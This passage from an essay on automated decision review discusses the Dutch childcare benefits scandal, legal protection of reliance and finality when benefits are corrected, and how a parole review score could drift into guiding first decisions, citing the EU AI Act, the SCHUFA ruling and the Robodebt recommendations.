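From 2013, the authority used a risk classification model to help choose which applications to check. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications, scored each new one, and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official. One of its features was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials received no information about why an application had scored highly, so they had no particular discrepancy to examine.

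The national ombudsman had criticised the authority's treatment of 232 families as disproportionate in 2017, but the country's highest administrative court kept upholding the all-or-nothing rule until 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee found in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the administrative courts, and the government resigned the following month. The data protection authority had also found that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

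Officials initially estimated that about 26,000 parents had been wronged. The government has since recognised more than 30,000 as victims and offered each of them at least €30,000.

The model was only one cause. Officials found many of the families by investigating childcare agencies they suspected of fraud, and the all-or-nothing rule would have been cruel even if the authority had chosen its targets at random. But the model helped determine who faced that rule. Review by an official offered little protection when the official, the law and the courts were all equally harsh. The Commission's draft would classify a system like this as high-risk even though a person makes the final decision.

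### Reversing a refusal and reversing a grant

Suppose an official wrongly refuses one family a benefit of €5,000 and wrongly grants it to another. Two years later, an audit finds both mistakes. Paying the first family late is better than never paying it. The second family spent the money on childcare because the state had told them they were entitled to it, and now they have to repay it. If the state had refused them at the start, one parent might have worked fewer hours or a grandparent might have helped. Correcting the decision can't give them back those choices.

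Lawyers call what the second family did "reliance", and many legal systems protect it. Germany's code of social law, for example, requires agencies to withdraw an unlawful refusal of benefits even after the appeal deadline has passed, and to make up to four years of back payments. But an agency usually can't withdraw an unlawful grant if the person relied on it and that reliance deserves protection, as it normally does when they have spent the money. The law doesn't protect people who knew the grant was wrong, or who obtained it by giving false information deliberately or through gross negligence.

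A related principle is finality, which holds that a decision should at some point become safe from further challenge. Finality lets people plan, and it spares them from having to prove something after the evidence has disappeared. The US Social Security Administration can reopen a decision on disability insurance for any reason within a year, and for good cause within four years. After that, it generally needs a special reason such as fraud. Australia's parliament, by contrast, abolished a six-year limit on recovering benefit debts in 2016. The Robodebt commission recommended restoring the limit because it saw no reason to treat people on benefits differently from other debtors.

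Finality can also keep a wrongful refusal in place, so corrections in a person's favour shouldn't face the same deadline as corrections against them. Criminal law makes a similar distinction, since a convicted person can usually appeal, while many countries restrict retrials after an acquittal.

The difference affects how much evidence a reviewer should require. If wrongly reclaiming a benefit is four times as bad as leaving an overpayment alone, then by the same arithmetic as for heart tests and bail, the reviewer should reclaim the money only when the chance that the grant was wrong is above 80%. If leaving a wrongful refusal in place is four times as bad as paying someone who isn't entitled, the reviewer should reverse a refusal when the chance that it was wrong is above 20%.

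Even a flag that a reviewer later dismisses can do harm if it starts an investigation. Imagine that an agency screens 100,000 past payments, of which 2,000 were too high. Its model flags 90% of the overpayments and 5% of the correct payments, or 1,800 and 4,900 cases. Nearly three-quarters of the flagged people owe nothing. If the agency sends every flagged person a letter demanding old receipts, it burdens these 4,900 people, and some will lose money because they threw the receipts away. If the agency were instead looking for wrongful refusals, mistaken flags at this rate would only take up reviewers' time.

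Agencies have good reasons to reverse some grants. Money lost to fraud isn't available for other claimants, and a parole board that learns, before releasing a prisoner, that he has made a serious threat may need to withdraw parole to protect someone. When the mistake was the agency's own, it can often stop future payments without reclaiming past ones, which limits the public's loss without making a family repay money it spent in good faith.

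The case for lighter rules is therefore much stronger for a tool that looks only for wrongful refusals. In the earlier example of two groups of parole candidates, automatically reversing unusual decisions would have taken parole away from 300 people, and calling the process correction does not justify that risk.

### When a review score starts to guide decisions

In the Loomis case, the Wisconsin court acknowledged that COMPAS's developers had intended it to help the corrections department with treatment, supervision and parole, and had not designed it for sentencing. The court still let judges use it in sentencing, provided that the reports containing the scores warned them about its limits.

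A score built for reviewing past parole decisions could similarly come to influence new ones. Commissioners whose refusals keep getting flagged might reasonably ask to see the score before they rule. Managers with a backlog might then schedule shorter hearings for candidates with low scores. The board could end up relying on the model for its first decisions without anyone having proposed to automate them.

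The score would also become less useful for finding mistakes. Suppose a board hears 100 candidates, each with a predicted 10% chance of parole, and commissioners who haven't seen the score grant parole to 10 of them. Once they can see it, they grant parole to only 3. Seven people who would have been released are now refused, and the review won't flag their cases because refusal is normal for candidates like them. The board's decisions would look more consistent, and it might report that as an improvement.

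The AI Act partly addresses this by tying its duties to a system's intended purpose. An agency that changes an exempt system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. The Commission gives the example of a border authority that analyses old cases to find patterns of document fraud. The analysis isn't high-risk while it only informs general indicators or staffing, but applying the patterns to named travellers would bring it under the high-risk rules.

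Some organisations will also have to assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they use it, and update the assessment if relevant facts change. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is taking comments on a template for these assessments until January 2027. An exempt review tool doesn't need an assessment, so the duty helps only if someone notices that the tool's use has changed.

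In a 2023 ruling, the Court of Justice applied a better test, based on how people use a score. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated scores for lenders but made no loans. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision under data protection law if the lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a parole board couldn't avoid responsibility by calling its score a review aid if commissioners nearly always followed it.

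The Robodebt commission proposed safeguards for automated decisions that would also suit review tools. It said agencies should explain in plain language how they use automation, give people a clear way to seek review, and make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also proposed that the government consider a separate body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

A parole board could add simple barriers against drift. It could calculate scores only after commissioners issue their decisions, show them only to the review unit, and delete them after the review. It could train later versions only on decisions that commissioners made without seeing a score. The law authorising the tool could also forbid using a flag to withdraw a grant. A board that wanted to look for wrongful grants would then have to build a separate system and meet the full set of rules for it.
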